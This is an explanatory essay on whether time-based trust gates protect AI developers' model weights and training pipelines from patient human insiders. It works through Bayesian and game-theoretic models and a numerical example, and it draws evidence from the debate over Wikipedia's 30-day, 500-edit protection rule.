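# Time-based trust gates as a defence against patient insiders in AI development

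## What a time gate is and whom it is meant to stop

A time-based trust gate, or time gate, is a rule that withholds access until a person has served, or an account has existed, for a set period. Online communities apply such rules to new accounts, and employers can apply them to new staff. A company that builds advanced AI systems would use a time gate to keep newcomers away from whatever a thief or saboteur would most want until it has had time to get to know them.

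An AI developer might hire an engineer and give her access on a schedule. She could read and change the company's code in month 1, start training jobs (the long computations that produce a model) in month 6, and open the files that hold the finished model in month 24. This is graduated access, which comes in steps that each require more time, vetting or demonstrated work than the last. The schedule in this example combines graduated access with time gates, but a time gate may have only one step, and graduated access could depend only on vetting or demonstrated work.

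But if the engineer took the job to copy the model, she can do two years of good work and then get access to it. She would be a patient insider, someone with legitimate access who behaves well for as long as it takes to reach a valuable target.

### What lies behind the gate

The files in month 24 contain the model weights, the numbers a trained AI model has learned. An insider who copied them could run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the risks of stolen weights to those of openly released ones, except that a thief might apply none of the usual mitigations. It records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says the developer's public precautions may become irrelevant once somebody else holds the weights.

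The training pipeline is the data, code and machines that produce a model, and an insider with access to it could corrupt the next model without touching the current one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists several points of entry, including synthetic training data, evaluations, the training code and the AI systems that grade a model's answers.

An oversight role is a post with power to approve, monitor, audit or investigate the work of others. An insider in such a post could endanger a model's weights without ever opening them, by approving an accomplice's request or steering an investigation away from the person responsible. Anthropic, for example, has hired former US intelligence personnel into "internal risk" jobs to monitor the company's employees, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

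A gate protects only what the company has put behind it, and the month-1 step can give more access than it appears to. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), former OpenAI employees and others familiar with its practices said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The size of the code may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI responded that it keeps the weights out of the shared codebase and holds much of its most sensitive work in separate ones with strict controls.

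### Infiltrators and turned insiders

British security agencies have used the word "insider" in two senses. *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes every employee. *Reducing Insider Risk*, from the NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, reserves the word for a person who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, likewise define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The narrower sense suits the study of gates better, because a gate is supposed to separate the few people who would abuse their access from everyone else who has it.

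CPNI also distinguishes infiltrators, who seek a job in order to carry out a hostile act, from turned insiders, who join in good faith and later choose, or are recruited, to do harm. Most of the argument about gates depends on this distinction. Constantin reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing warns American investors about both kinds. It describes applicants "seeking employment under false identities" and says that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Turned insiders seem to be much more common, since *An outsider's perspective on insider risk* attributes 6% of incidents to deliberate infiltration, citing a 2013 study.

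If the engineer is an infiltrator, her intention exists from the first day, so an examination during her 24 months could in principle find something, such as a false work history or an unexplained contact. If she turns in month 40, even a perfect examination in month 24 would rightly have passed her, because there was nothing to find yet.

A foreign service that recruits an insider instead of planting one does not have to wait, because it can approach someone who passed the gate years ago. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service's *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2026* (2026) reports that foreign states are increasingly targeting insiders for espionage. The defences that still work against a long-serving recruit are those that do not depend on the hiring date. These include continuous vetting, which replaces checks at long intervals with ongoing checks on people who already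 have access, and two-person authorisation, which requires a second person to approve any sensitive action.

A gate does affect recruitment indirectly, because it leaves fewer people worth approaching. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that the research organisation RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights made reducing the number of authorised staff a priority. But a company could get the same benefit by capping that number, however it chose the people, without making anyone wait.

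Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into those an organisation applies before it trusts a person, such as screening, and those it applies afterwards, such as monitoring. A time gate belongs to both groups. In month 12, the company trusts the engineer with its code but not yet with its weights. The greatest benefit of this arrangement is that, if the company monitors how she uses the code, it can use what it learns to screen her for access to the weights.

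### Time, work and approval

By the time the engineer reaches month 24, she has usually also built up a record of useful work, and a manager or security officer has agreed to extend her access. It is easy to mistake the effect of the record or the approval for an effect of the elapsed time.

Elapsed time is easy to verify and hard to dispute, but it shows only that an employee stayed and that nobody dismissed her. Demonstrated work shows more, because not everyone can do it, but it mostly shows skill. Martin and Mercer give four dimensions of trustworthiness in people: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Two years of sound code is good evidence of competence and consistency, but a capable infiltrator has both. The employee's intentions are still in question, and the code provides almost no evidence about them.

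Human approval is the only one of the three that can respond to something no rule foresaw, such as a colleague's unease, but it is also the one that a likeable or persistent person can influence. If an infiltrator waits two years and then gets in, the approver may have stopped checking, in which case a longer wait would not have helped. A gate's apparent success may likewise be due to the approver rather than the wait.

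Access also tends to grow with length of service even when no one plans it. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which employees keep old permissions when they change roles and so accumulate more than any single role requires. Graduated access makes the growth deliberate but does not prevent privilege creep. An engineer who has changed teams twice by month 24 may still hold many permissions that the schedule does not include.

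### What the wait could accomplish

The most obvious function of a gate is delay. For two years the engineer cannot open the weights from her own account. NPSA holds that a deliberate insider act needs capability, opportunity and motivation. Delay removes the opportunity for a while, but it does not reduce her motivation, and her capability grows as she learns the company's systems. The model she can copy in month 24 is also presumably better than the one she would have found in month 1. Delay helps most when the adversary needs something by a certain date, or when the developer uses the interval to improve its other defences.

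A gate may also require more resources from the adversary. An intelligence service that places an engineer has to support her for two years, maintain any cover story she needs and do without her elsewhere. The salary the developer pays her offsets part of the expense.

Honest staff have to wait too, and there are far more of them. The share of staff who must wait can be roughly estimated from a company's growth. If staff numbers grow by a fraction *g* each year, the people who were there 24 months ago make up at most 1/(1 + *g*)² of today's staff, and less if any have left. The last column below applies this formula to the data firm Zeki's growth rates for research and engineering staff, as reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

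| Developer | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Largest share who could have 24 months' service |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 97% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 152% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 62% |

If growth has slowed lately, the true shares could be higher. Still, on these figures a strict 24-month gate at Anthropic would shut out at least five in six of its researchers and engineers. Few companies in a race would accept that for long. AsiaOne reports that Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Companies would probably keep making exceptions, each based on somebody's judgement instead of time served.

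The wait also gives an organisation time to observe the person. Its value depends on the detection rate while waiting, which is the chance per month that someone discovers an infiltrator before she passes the gate. Formal models of gates treat this rate as a central quantity. According to NPSA, people on the way to a harmful act often show personal vulnerabilities, stress, and then concerning behaviour at work, such as antagonism, withdrawal or unauthorised access. These signs mostly describe a turned insider in the making, someone whose life or job is going wrong. An infiltrator who is content in her work and has resolved to break no rules until month 24 might show none of them.

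Martin and Mercer write that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable predictors of insider risk in people. The most capable insiders may never be detected, and organisations tend to treat a lack of evidence of insiders as evidence that there are none. Two years without any sign of trouble could mean that there was nothing to see or that nobody was equipped to see it.

Finally, a gate might discourage people who will not wait. Martin and Mercer count deterrence among the useful measures against insiders, including discouraging bad actors from applying at all. How well a wait deters people depends on who is applying. An opportunist uses whatever access they have when a grievance or an offer comes along. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions press accounts of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Little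 is public about that incident, but a gate on training jobs could plausibly have kept a junior employee from doing such damage. A patient adversary has a plan and often works for someone else. RAND's Security Levels for AI run from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes as a posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. A two-year wait is unlikely to deter such an institution.

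Waiting discourages honest people too. Fortune (2025) cites data from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that Anthropic retained 80% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. A third of OpenAI's recent hires therefore left before they could have passed a 24-month gate. An infiltrator's mission gives her a reason to stay that those employees lacked. If infiltrators are more likely than honest hires to stay for two years, and they aren't caught, they will make up a larger share of the people who pass the gate than of the people who were hired.

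The case for time gates against patient insiders therefore depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether good behaviour during the wait is evidence of good intentions. It is evidence only if infiltrators are less likely than honest employees to keep it up, or if the organisation catches a fair number of those who try. If an infiltrator can behave just as well for just as long, the company knows no more about her intentions after 24 spotless months than it did in month 1. The second question is whether the wait burdens the adversary more than it burdens honest staff, counting everyone who has to wait and the work they cannot do in the meantime. A gate that provided no evidence might still be worth keeping if it made infiltration hard enough. If it also did little to hinder the adversary, it would mainly burden honest staff.

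## When waiting stops an infiltrator: models and a worked example

An infiltrator has good reason to behave well until she gets the access she wants. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. He wrote that reliability "can only be communicated through actions". People become credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, or by performing useful services. An enemy can do the same, and may eventually benefit from exploiting the reputation she has built. Salonen and Wiberg (1987) applied the idea to politics in *Reputation Pays*, with spies among their examples. They argued that an enemy has an incentive to act like a friend because it increases her later opportunities.

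*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) summarises two versions that Sobel worked out. In the first, an adviser sends reports to a decision-maker, and the stakes are random each time. In the second, a lender chooses the size of a loan, and the borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, invests it or defaults. The loans grow gradually.

In the version of Sobel's model with random stakes, the enemy has to weigh a fairly good opportunity now against a better one that may never come. A published 24-month gate removes that uncertainty, because the infiltrator knows what she will get and when. Sobel's enemy is also an enemy from the start, so the model covers infiltrators but not turned insiders.

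### What a clean record proves

If an enemy can act like a friend, how much should good conduct count? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives an exact answer. It is simplest in odds, meaning the number of infiltrators for each honest employee:

odds after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | infiltrator) ÷ P(record | honest)

The two probabilities are the chance that an infiltrator would have produced this record and the chance that an honest employee would have.

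Suppose 1 hire in 500 is an infiltrator, so the odds that a given hire is one are 1 to 499, and 90% of honest staff go two years without breaking a security rule. If 90% of infiltrators also do so, a clean record leaves the odds unchanged. If only 45% do, a clean record halves the odds. But an infiltrator with training and a strong motive may well be more careful than her colleagues, who share passwords because they have nothing to hide. If 99% of infiltrators keep a clean record, having one raises the odds by a tenth, which makes it very weak evidence that someone is an infiltrator.

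The length of the wait matters only if infiltrators and honest staff differ in their chance of getting through a given month without trouble. If their chances are equal, each clean month multiplies the odds that someone is honest by one, so 60 clean months are no better evidence than six. If infiltrators are slightly more likely to slip each month, the effect compounds, and getting through a long wait can be strong evidence of honesty.

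### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A developer hires 10,000 people, of whom 20, or 0.2%, are infiltrators. It keeps all of them away from the model weights for 24 months, and in that time 36% of the honest staff leave, slightly more than the third of recent hires that OpenAI lost over two years. The infiltrators stay unless the company catches them.

If no infiltrators are detected, all 20 reach month 24, along with about 6,390 honest employees. The infiltrator share rises from 0.2% to about 0.31% because only honest employees left during the wait. If 2% of the remaining infiltrators are detected each month, about 62% (0.98²⁴) last the full period. At 5% a month, about 29% (0.95²⁴) do.

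| Detection rate per month | Infiltrators left after 24 months | Infiltrator share after 24 months | Infiltrator share after 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.31% | 0.49% |
| 1% | 79% | 0.25% | 0.30% |
| 2% | 62% | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 5% | 29% | 0.09% | 0.04% |

The gate lowers the infiltrator share only if the company catches infiltrators faster than honest people leave. Losing 36% of honest staff over 24 months is about 1.8% a month, so a monthly detection rate of 2% barely lowers the share, and a rate of 1% leaves the company worse off than if it had picked people at random on their first day. When the detection rate is lower than the rate at which honest people leave, a longer gate raises the infiltrator share further. A company that kept 80% of its honest staff over two years would need a detection rate above only about 0.9% a month.

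False alarms raise the threshold. If the vetting also drove out 0.2% of honest staff each month, the company would have to detect about 2.0% of infiltrators a month to break even.

The share is the right measure if the company gives access to a fixed number of people. If it needs 100 people to work with the weights, the expected number of infiltrators among them is 100 times the share: 0.2 with no gate, 0.31 with a gate and no detection, and 0.09 with 5% detection. If it gives access to everyone who passes, the number of infiltrators matters more, and any detection reduces it. With 2% detection a month, 12 infiltrators would get through instead of 20, though the share hardly changes.

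The detection rate is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. A company can count the infiltrators it caught, but to calculate the rate it would also need to know how many it missed.

### Raising the stakes slowly

So far the infiltrator has waited for the gate to open. Perhaps a company could arrange her access so that waiting was not worthwhile and she would reveal herself early over something small. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studied two partners who are unsure of each other. They set the stakes jointly, but each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Each is either a good type, who could cooperate indefinitely if everyone's motives were known, or a bad type, who could not. Hua and Watson describe the result as showing that two good types can always establish lasting cooperation, however suspicious they were at first, provided they start small.

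Hua and Watson's own version is closer to employment, with a manager who is unsure of a new worker. In each period the manager chooses a level of trust, *a*, between 0 and 1. If the worker cooperates, both earn *a*. If she betrays, she earns *a* times *x*, the manager loses *a* times *c*, and the relationship ends. Only the worker knows *x*. She is a bad type if she would gain more from one betrayal at full trust than from cooperating at full trust for ever. In the numerical example, a payoff next period is worth about 90% of the same payoff now, so a worker is a bad type if her *x* is above about 10.5.

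A bad type will betray eventually, and the schedule determines when. If she betrays now she gets *ax*. If she cooperates once and betrays in the next period, when the level of trust is *a′*, she gets *a* + *δa′x*, where *δ* is the discount factor of about 0.9. She therefore prefers to betray now only if

*a′*/*a* < (*x* − 1)/(*δx*)

A worker with an *x* of 30 would rather wait if the stakes rise by more than 6.8% a period, and one with an *x* of 11.5 would rather wait if they rise by more than 0.9%. With a single population of workers, Hua and Watson construct one schedule under which every bad type betrays in the first period and another under which they all cooperate until trust reaches its maximum in period 30. If a betrayal harms the manager more than it benefits even the worker keenest to betray, the manager does best with the schedule that exposes every bad type in the first period.

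A time gate on model weights is a very steep schedule. Suppose an infiltrator discounts the future by 1% a month and the company catches 2% of infiltrators a month. Weights she can reach in month 24 are worth 0.99²⁴ × 0.98²⁴, or about 48%, of what they would be worth to her today. She will settle for what she can reach in month 1 only if it is worth at least 48% as much as the weights, so she will wait if the weights are worth a hundred times as much.

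To remove the infiltrator's reason to wait, the developer would have to limit growth in the value of what she can reach to about 3% a month. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take nearly 13 years. With 5% detection, it would still take more than six. Her salary would make her more willing to wait, so the schedule would have to be even slower, while the burden of maintaining her cover would allow a somewhat faster one. AI companies are unlikely to adopt such a slow schedule, so a practical gate cannot be expected to make a rational infiltrator reveal herself early.

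*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser who informs a decision-maker with a possible hidden bias. If the potential bias is large, the stakes stay very small for a long time and rise quickly towards the end. This schedule gives a biased decision-maker a reason to behave well in the meantime, which suits the adviser, who could no longer work with her once she had revealed her bias. A developer guarding its weights has a different problem, because it wants an infiltrator to reveal themselves as early as possible.

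Slow schedules are also hard to stick to. If every bad type betrays in the first period, the manager knows by the second that the remaining worker is good and has no reason to make her wait longer. But a bad type who expects the manager to relent will behave well in the first period. *Starting Small and Commitment*, a companion to Watson's paper, drops the requirement that arrangements survive renegotiation and finds that good and bad types separate quickly in the most efficient ones. This is an argument for a fixed time gate over a manager's discretion, because a rule that nobody may shorten is a form of commitment. A company that makes exceptions for promising staff loses that benefit.

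Two features of these models limit their usefulness to a developer. First, in the models, the manager always notices a betrayal. In practice, an engineer who quietly copies some low-value code in month 3 may go unnoticed, in which case the company suffers a small loss and learns nothing from it. Second, Hua and Watson consider cooperation viable if the manager gains on average, after counting the losses to bad types along the way. That standard is sensible for loans and sales contracts, but a company cannot recover stolen weights, and an average gain would do little to make up for the theft.

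### Making newcomers pay

A wait might keep infiltrators out even if it revealed nothing about them, because it could demand more time and effort than they are willing to give. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out what such a burden can achieve in online communities, where people can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. Wikipedia's rule of 30 days and 500 edits addresses a similar problem.

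In the model, players meet at random in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. Some players leave each period and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can change names for free, and one who does looks exactly like a newcomer.

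If names were permanent, players could cooperate almost all the time by punishing anyone who had cheated in the previous period. When names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by starting again under a new one. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting that veterans will cheat them some of the time. If 10% of players leave each period, the formula implies that veterans must cheat the newcomers they meet in about 58% of periods, so that a player loses as much by starting over as they gain by cheating once. The community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would have produced. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

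This supports some suspicion of newcomers but only weakly supports making them wait. When a veteran cheats a cooperating newcomer, the veteran gains 1 and the newcomer loses 2, so veterans receive half of the newcomers' dues and the other half is lost. Friedman and Resnick found that slow starts, in which newcomers play for low stakes until they have a reputation, are less efficient. They also call time-consuming registration "clearly wasteful". When an AI developer makes an honest engineer wait, nobody gets the work she could have done.

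The dues are also small because the temptation is small. Cheating once raises a player's payoff by 1, as much as one period of cooperation earns. An infiltrator who wants model weights plans to cheat once, for a prize worth far more than a month of honest work, and does not need to come back afterwards. Dues that matched such a prize would drive away everyone else. The model allows for a few malicious players who enjoy harming others, and the community survives them, but the dues do not stop them.

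Friedman and Resnick preferred a different remedy, an identifier that each person can obtain only once in each community. It restores nearly full cooperation without punishing newcomers. An employer can do something similar by verifying identities. This stops an infiltrator it has caught from applying again under another name, but whoever sent her can still send someone else.

For a single theft, the question is whether the prize justifies the wait. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *T* the number of months, *δ* the monthly discount factor, *d* the detection rate and *C* the total cost of waiting. The gate deters the infiltrator if

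*δᵀ* × (1 − *d*)*ᵀ* × *V* < *C*

The left side is the prize, discounted for delay and for the chance that the company catches her first. The right side includes the expense of supporting her, the value of whatever else she could have been doing and the expected punishment if she is caught, minus her salary. If her salary exceeds the sum of the other terms, *C* is negative and no wait will deter her.

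With a discount of 1% a month and no detection, the condition implies that a 24-month gate deters an infiltrator only if the prize is worth less than about 1.3 times the cost of waiting. The limit rises to about 2.1 times the cost if the developer detects 2% of infiltrators a month, and to about 4.4 times if it detects 5%. If the wait costs a foreign service $1 million net of the infiltrator's salary, even a gate with 5% monthly detection would deter it only from prizes worth less than about $4.4 million. A leading AI model is presumably worth much more than that to a rival state. To protect a $100 million prize, the developer would have to catch about 17% of infiltrators every month.

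The condition also treats *V* as fixed. If the weights become 1% more valuable each month as the company trains better models, that growth almost exactly cancels the discount, and delay no longer deters anyone.

### Infiltrators who do not fit the assumptions

Some infiltrators will give up during a two-year wait. Living with a secret for that long is hard, and they might come to like their colleagues or prefer their salary to their mission. In the worked example, an infiltrator who gives up and leaves counts the same as one the company catches. If 1% give up each month and the company catches another 1%, the combined rate is about 2%, just above the threshold. Infiltrators giving up is the best hope for a gate without much detection, though it is hard to see how a company could measure how often this happens, and the people most likely to give up are probably not the ones a capable intelligence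 service would send.

The example also gives every infiltrator the same chance of detection. Suppose instead that half are careless, and the company catches 10% of them a month, while the other half are careful and it catches none. The average detection rate still starts at 5% a month, but after 24 months about 54% of the infiltrators remain instead of 29%, and more than nine in ten of those are careful. Most of the benefit comes in the first year. From about month 14, honest staff leave at a higher rate than the company catches infiltrators, so the infiltrator share starts to rise again. On these assumptions, a gate of a little over a year would do better than one of two years.

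Handlers with budgets weaken deterrence, a problem Friedman and Resnick anticipated when they considered charging newcomers a fee. In their example, wealthy players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones, and a fee large enough to make the wealthy behave keeps the poor out. More generally, they concluded that the best fee will often exclude some people and still fail to deter the richest. A wait has an advantage over a fee because nobody can pay to shorten it. But a handler can pay someone else to wait, and can do other work in the meantime. The risk of prison might weigh heavily on the infiltrator, but the handler who sent her doesn't share it.

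An adversary can also send several people. If the company has a 5% chance of detecting an infiltrator each month, a single infiltrator has a 29% chance of lasting 24 months. If the chances of catching each one are independent, an adversary who sends three has a 65% chance that at least one gets through, and one who sends seven has a 91% chance. At 2% a month, sending two gives an 85% chance. The chances may not be independent, since catching one infiltrator could lead investigators to others who used the same references or contacts, so a careful adversary would have to keep them apart. An adversary who places someone every six months waits two years for the first to reach the gate. After that, another reaches it every six months, except for those the company has already caught.

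The assumption that conduct at low stakes predicts conduct at high stakes seems the hardest to defend. Atakan and colleagues assume that a biased person is biased in the same way in every decision, and they note that their model therefore suits related decisions, such as a series of investments. Fixing bugs and accessing model weights are not related in that sense. An infiltrator sent to copy the weights has no reason to fix a bug badly, so good work is as likely from her as from an honest colleague. By Bayes' rule, it then leaves the odds that she is an infiltrator unchanged, however much of it she does. A low-stakes task can expose her only if it offers something she wants and an honest colleague would leave alone. Even then, she has to want it enough to risk her chance of copying the weights.

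## Wikipedia's rule of 30 days and 500 edits

Since 2016, the English-language Wikipedia has used a time gate to protect some of its most disputed articles. Only accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits can edit them. People banned from Wikipedia often return under new names and behave well until they can edit the pages they care about. Wikipedians call such an account a sockpuppet, which is an account run under a false identity by someone who already has, or has lost, another one.

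The stakes are far lower than with model weights, because any editor can undo a bad edit. But Wikipedia's records are unusually open, and volunteers have used them to count how many of the accounts that passed the gate were later blocked by administrators.

### Two steps

Anyone can edit most articles. The first additional level of access is autoconfirmed status, which the software grants once an account is 4 days old and has made 10 edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Change autoconfirmed settings on enwiki*, a 2008 request to the site's engineers, cites a poll in which 83% of voters wanted to raise the number of edits to at least 10. Ten years later, according to Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2018), editors made confirmed status a requirement for creating articles, with 88.8% support.

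The second step is extended confirmed status. The page counts below come from Wikipedia's request for comment on the extended confirmed definition (2025), a discussion about whether to lengthen the wait.

| Status | Requirement | Pages it guards | Articles among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoconfirmed | 4 days and 10 edits | about 64,800 | about 18,100 |
| Extended confirmed | 30 days and 500 edits | about 11,400 | about 7,800 |

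Those 7,800 articles are only about 0.1% of the English Wikipedia, but protected articles attract many readers. *Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found that articles with some form of protection received about 15% of all page views in 2022, although less than 1% of pages are protected at any time.

Editors wanted the second step because a determined person could pass the first by making 10 trivial edits and waiting four days. Full protection, the strongest measure, lets only administrators edit. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that rules on Wikipedia's worst disputes, therefore set a threshold of 30 days and 500 edits for editing articles on the Arab–Israeli conflict and on Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that grew out of video-game culture. Engineers created extended confirmed status in 2016 to enforce this threshold.

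That August, according to Wikipedia's request for comment on extended confirmed protection policy, editors agreed to allow the new protection on any topic where the weaker kind had failed. This option had almost twice as many supporters as the two narrower ones combined, though many of them wanted administrators to use it sparingly. Its use has grown anyway. In September 2021 the committee adopted a standard procedure for closing a whole topic to newer accounts, according to Wikipedia's general sanctions page. Wikipedia's rough guide to extended confirmed protection lists topics including the Russo-Ukrainian War, Kurds and Kurdistan, and caste in South Asia. Articles strictly about the Arab–Israeli conflict now get the protection by default, even if nobody has disrupted them.

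### The figures behind the 2025 proposal

In May 2025 the editor WhatamIdoing proposed raising the wait from 30 days to 90 while keeping the 500-edit requirement. Two other volunteers, Cryptic and Sean.hoyland, had compiled most of the supporting figures. Administrators had blocked about 13% of all extended confirmed accounts, but more than a third of those that qualified in their first month. About 10% of the blocked accounts had qualified that early, compared with 2.5% of the unblocked ones.

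These figures are consistent under Bayes' rule. Qualifying in the first month is four times as common among blocked accounts as among others, so it multiplies the 13-to-87 odds of a block by four, which gives a probability of about 37%. Qualifying this fast is therefore fairly strong evidence against an account, even though an account can do it without breaking any rule.

The same figures imply that administrators block 130 of every 1,000 extended confirmed accounts, and that 13 of those 130 made their 500 edits within 30 days. About 22 of the 870 unblocked accounts did too. The 30-day wait therefore delays only about 3.5% of the accounts that pass. The rest took more than 30 days to make 500 edits, and the median account took about a year, so Wikipedia's rule is mostly a work requirement.

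The figures cover only abusers who were caught. An unidentified sockpuppet counts as an unblocked account. *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* (Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues, 2021) describes one that nearly won administrator rights in 2021. A careful operator would probably take longer over the 500 edits than a careless one. Very fast editing also attracts attention, so administrators may catch a larger share of the abusers who hurry. Both effects would make haste look like a better sign of bad intentions than it is.

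A block also does not prove that someone joined to cause trouble. Nearly all the blocks were indefinite, but the totals include both infiltrators, such as returning banned users, and turned insiders, who began misbehaving years after joining.

An editor called Pinguinn compared the proposal to the mistake described by the Lucas critique in economics, which is to assume that a pattern people produce under one policy will persist when the policy changes. Many abusers make 500 edits in 30 days because the rule requires it. With a 90-day rule, they could spread the same edits over three months and look much like the tenth of unblocked accounts that already reach 500 edits in that time, so the longer wait might remove the pattern that seemed to justify it. Sean.hoyland, who had helped to compile the data, called this a strong argument and agreed that nobody could predict the effect of a change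 from the figures.

### Casual and determined abusers

WhatamIdoing argued that a longer wait would make little difference to honest editors, since about 90% of them take more than 90 days to make 500 edits anyway. It would make abuse harder, and some abusers would get bored and find something else to do. WhatamIdoing accepted that it would not stop the most determined people but thought it worth discouraging the rest. Novem Linguae supported that reasoning and argued that making something harder to get always has some effect.

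WhatamIdoing also said that the change would affect 36% of "bad actors", but it is unclear from the published figures where this number comes from. It is close to the share of first-month qualifiers whom administrators later blocked, but that is a different quantity. Only 10% of blocked accounts qualified in their first month, though others presumably qualified between day 30 and day 90 and would also have had to wait longer. Even if 36% is right, of every 1,000 accounts, the change would have delayed about 47 that were blocked and about 87 that were not. Most of the unblocked accounts would have waited less than the full extra 60 days.

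Pppery, one of the first to oppose the change, replied that anyone willing to make 500 edits and wait a month would probably wait two more. Another opponent, ActivelyDisinterested, predicted that the number of new sockpuppets reaching the gate would fall for 60 days and then return to its old level. This must be right if abusers open new accounts at a steady rate.

But people who are caught can face the delay again. Checkusers, the few volunteers who can see the technical logs of other people's accounts, sometimes find all of one person's sockpuppets at once. WhatamIdoing pointed out that after each such discovery, the operator would have to start again and wait 90 days instead of 30. The longer wait would therefore have the most effect on people whom checkusers can already catch, and would delay the others only once, by an extra 60 days.

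The disagreement depends on how many abusers are casual, and nobody in the discussion had evidence on that. Few casual abusers may remain by this stage, since making 500 edits already takes a lot of effort.

Opponents worried more about newcomers. ViridianPenguin argued that people often come to Wikipedia because they care about a contentious subject, and that a month of learning elsewhere before writing about it is bearable but several months might not be. AlphaBetaGamma said that a 90-day rule would have made them quit when they started. Another opponent, jp×g, argued that the proposal's main statistic, the high share of sockpuppets among accounts that qualify quickly, might mean the barriers are already so high that mainly people with previous experience get over them. A gate without detection had the same effect in the worked example above.

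Limited evidence suggests that the rule has not deterred newcomers. Sean.hoyland sampled thousands of articles about the Arab–Israeli conflict and saw no sign that restrictions had reduced the number of people editing them. WhatamIdoing noted that the number of active editors across Wikipedia held steady from 2016, when the extended confirmed rule began, until the pandemic in 2020. Neither comparison shows how many people would have joined without the rule.

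### What happens to protected articles

Most independent research concerns the four-day step. Ruprechter and colleagues compared 24,154 pairs of similar articles. In each pair, administrators had granted a request to protect one article and refused a request to protect the other. Over the following 12 weeks, protection slightly helped articles that were already good and slightly harmed poor ones, probably because vandals could do more damage to good articles and new contributors could do more to improve poor ones. The effects were small, mostly around 5% of a standard deviation in a quality score.

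The score reflects features such as references, headings and length, and does not measure accuracy. A patient editor who slants a long, well-referenced article would not lower its score, so the study has little bearing on the abuse that a longer wait is supposed to prevent.

Protection may also drive away editors. *Peer-Produced Moderation* (Ajmani, Vincent and Chancellor, 2023) studied 108 protected articles on internet culture and found that 75–85% of the people who had edited them before protection did not return. Some of them would presumably not have returned anyway. *Page Protection* (Ajmani, 2023) compared protected articles with similar unprotected ones and found large changes in the number of editors, but no way to predict whether it would rise or fall.

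The best evidence on the 30-day step comes from *Wikipedia in Wartime* (Kurek, Budak and Gilbert, 2024), which draws on interviews with 13 experienced editors of articles about the Russia–Ukraine war. The editors agreed that restricting the whole topic to extended confirmed accounts had reduced disruption but not ended it. People with new accounts filled discussion pages with unhelpful criticism and personal attacks. Experienced users did more to undermine the articles' reliability, and some of them misapplied Wikipedia's own policies to favour one side. A waiting period can do little about people who have already completed it and learned the rules. All 13 interviewees had also passed the gate themselves, so their accounts are weak evidence of its effect on newcomers.

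Sean.hoyland came to a similar view from the data on the Arab–Israeli conflict. He found no evidence that the rule reduced sockpuppetry there, but thought it improved discussion pages, where newer accounts may only request edits.

### When the wait outlasts the evidence

The most damaging objection to the proposal was about record-keeping. When somebody edits Wikipedia, its servers log the IP address, which identifies the internet connection, and technical details of the browser. Checkusers compare these logs to find out whether two accounts belong to the same person. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the servers, deletes the logs after 90 days.

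Suppose administrators ban someone on 1 January and the person opens a new account the same day. Under the 30-day rule, the new account can qualify by 1 February. If the person uses it to disrupt a protected article on 2 February, a checkuser can compare its connection with that of the banned account, whose last logs are about a month old. Under a 90-day rule, the new account would qualify on 1 April. If the person disrupted the article on 2 April, the banned account's last edit would be 91 days old, and the logs that could have connected the two accounts would no longer exist.

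The timing matters because suspicion usually begins when someone misbehaves, and a patient person does that only after passing the gate. If the wait is as long as the retention period, the evidence expires before anyone has a reason to look for it. The new account's own early logs can also disappear, as Novem Linguae noted, so a checkuser could no longer see where its owner connected from while rushing through the first few hundred edits. An employer with a 24-month gate would create the same problem if it deleted its access logs after 12 months.

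The deletion of logs also makes one of the proposal's statistics harder to interpret. WhatamIdoing had reported that blocks for evading a ban become much less common by the time an account is 90 days old, which might mean that most evaders reveal themselves by then. Another editor, asilvering, pointed out that the logs are also deleted after 90 days, so administrators might instead be losing their means of catching evaders.

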